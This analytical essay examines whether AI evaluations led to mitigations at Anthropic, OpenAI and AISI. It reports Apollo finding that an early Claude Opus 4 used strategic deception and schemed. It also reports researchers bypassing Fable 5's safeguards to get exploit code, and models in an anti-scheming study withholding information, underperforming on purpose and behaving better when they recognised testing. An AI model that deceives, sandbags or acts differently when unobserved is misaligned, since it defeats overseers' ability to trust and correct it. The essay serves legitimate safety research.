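The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 do not clearly show that evaluations lead to mitigation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, to apply stricter protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to start improving them early.

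The plan also weakens the evidence from the contrast with Sonnet 4, which did not get the stricter safeguards. Opus 4 was the next most advanced model, so it would have received those safeguards under the plan whatever the results of the weapons-planning trial.

Evaluations still mattered, though probably more to Anthropic's preparations than to its final decision. One reason for the plan was that Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. In the same kind of trial, it had given participants an uplift of 1.53×, compared with 2.53× for Opus 4. The tests could also have affected how long the safeguards stayed, since Anthropic said it might remove them if further work showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

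People outside Anthropic supplied much of the evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days, and SecureBio and another firm helped build the virology tasks. Several external red-teamers said Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. But these people worked at Anthropic's invitation, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy made the decision, after an internal team had reviewed and criticised the test report.

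#### Apollo's advice against deployment

Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. It found that the model used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes repeated the deception when questioned. Apollo thought this version was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but the model schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

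Anthropic had already seen much of the same behaviour and attributed most of it to the version's willingness to obey harmful instructions, which the company had not yet corrected. After changing the training several times, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, Anthropic judged that it had largely fixed the problem. It also noted that in most of the tests Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which is not how people normally instruct an assistant. It still called the increase in deception compared with Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

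Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo tested, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. However, companies routinely keep training early versions, and Anthropic's own findings overlapped with Apollo's, so it is hard to say that Apollo caused the changes. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for not bringing Apollo back to test the final model. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit to conclude that the final model behaved about as well as others, and it had no results from Apollo's tests to confirm this. Repeating the original tests would have shown directly how much the training had helped.

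#### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as having reached the "high" level for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first time it had done so for a release. Although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm, it added safeguards as a precaution, including automated monitors that check conversations about biology and block dangerous answers.

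As with Opus 4, the company had warning that its models were approaching the threshold. OpenAI's tests of o3 in April had suggested that its models were close, and in June it warned that it expected future models to reach the high level. Evaluations therefore gave it time to prepare, even though no single score was decisive. Before launch, AISI's red team attacked the safeguards and found ways round them, which OpenAI then worked to block. This is good evidence that an outside evaluation improved a safeguard, but it doesn't show that outsiders persuaded OpenAI to adopt it.

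#### Mythos Preview

The link to testing is much clearer for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company says these findings led it to give the model only to a small number of partners, who would use it to defend important software. The decision cost Anthropic the income from a general release of its most capable model.

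Anthropic's formal if-then commitments did not require it to withhold the model from the public. The company said the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. A worrying result can therefore lead to action without a threshold agreed in advance. But if companies can choose whether to act, outsiders have less assurance that they will act next time, especially when a rival is about to release something similar.

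Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model, and Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment. However, it does not say that those results led to the decision to limit the release. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, so the published version could not have influenced the decision, but it gave security experts an independent account of what the model could do.

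Testing also affected what Anthropic did inside the company. Early signs suggested the model was unusually capable, so staff spent 24 hours checking it for misaligned behaviour before making it widely available to employees in February. The company had never done this before. Apollo has argued that testing just before public release comes too late, and in this case Anthropic had begun earlier.

#### The June 2026 suspension

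Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. This contradicts the claim that no outside finding has ever forced a company to act, although Anthropic acted only after releasing the models.

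According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that when it repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon report showed that the safeguards could fail, but not that the failure gave an attacker anything new.

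Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government's letter gave no details of its concerns. But the tests of weaker models were the right comparison, since a safeguard matters only if it blocks something an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. The episode shows the danger of acting on a red-team result before measuring how much harm it could lead to.

The suspension led Anthropic to add a mitigation, a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

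How much the new tests contributed to that reversal is uncertain. After a partial clearance on 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. It also quotes a security executive who thought restricting the models for long was too risky for the United States while China was making progress. The filter, the tests and the politics may all have contributed.

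The adviser's sweeping claim is therefore wrong, because evaluations contributed to decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict models before release. The narrower criticism of outside evaluators is better supported. In these five cases, only the Amazon finding seems to have forced a company to do something it had not already chosen, and Amazon is a business partner of Anthropic, not a specialist evaluator. METR, Apollo and AISI have influenced how companies fix problems, but there is no public case in which one of them stopped a release the developer wanted to make.

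### Evaluators who work on mitigation

Some evaluators also help to develop safeguards, so looking only at releases understates their contribution. AISI's red team does this by reporting weaknesses to developers. The New York Times says that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The team is therefore finding real faults, but fixing them has not yet produced a model without such gaps.

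Repeated attacks might still be making safeguards harder to break. In spring 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, whereas several organisations spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the companies, goals and team sizes differed. To measure progress properly, AISI would need to record how long the same team takes to break successive models' safeguards on the same set of requests.

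Finding a dangerous ability can also persuade a company to move staff into mitigation. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by transferring people from other teams. Two months earlier, it had announced what Mythos Preview could do in a cyberattack. The transfers are some of the best evidence that evaluations and mitigation complement each other, because they came after the company had measured the threat. Anthropic did not say what work the transferred staff had put aside.

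The AI Security Institute has also expanded its research and grants beyond testing. In March 2025 it set out how it would address the gap between what models can do and the measures available to control them, covering misuse and loss of control. The following month it announced 20 grants for making society more resilient to AI, worth up to £200,000 each and up to £4 million in total.

AISI's Alignment Project is larger. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control and making them behave as intended. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some could also get computing power. The initial funding equals almost a quarter of AISI's £66 million annual budget, although some of the funding came from partners and the grants run for longer than a year.

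The British government built the institute to evaluate models, and two years later the institute was raising money for alignment. Its evaluation work seems to have helped it do so, because it already had technical staff who could judge proposals and a reputation that attracted other funders. Ministers might have spent more on alignment if they had started with a research fund, but there is no sign that they were considering one in 2023. But the project creates a new problem for AISI's independence, because the project's partners include Amazon and Anthropic, and the institute tests Anthropic's models.

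Apollo and OpenAI connected evaluation to mitigation more directly in September 2025, when they published an experiment on training models not to scheme. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might do badly on a test on purpose and hide the reason.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles that told a model not to act covertly and to be open about conflicts between its instructions. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles before acting. This method, called deliberative alignment, is meant to teach a model to avoid wrong actions and to understand why they are wrong. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, the researchers ran 26 evaluations on the models before and after training. These evaluations differed from the training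 tasks and contained more than 180 test environments.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 29-fold |

For o3, covert actions fell from about 130 to about four in every 1,000 test runs. Apollo could not have shown this without the tests it had built as an evaluator, so evaluation clearly made this mitigation research possible. The experiment also used the time of people who might otherwise have tested other models, so it may have drawn researchers from evaluation into mitigation, the reverse of what critics of evaluations complain about.

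The result does not show that the models had stopped scheming altogether. Some of the remaining failures were serious, and a rate of 0.4% could still mean many incidents in a system that millions of people use. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking. They discovered this by reading the models' written reasoning, a method that would fail if future models reasoned in ways people can't follow.
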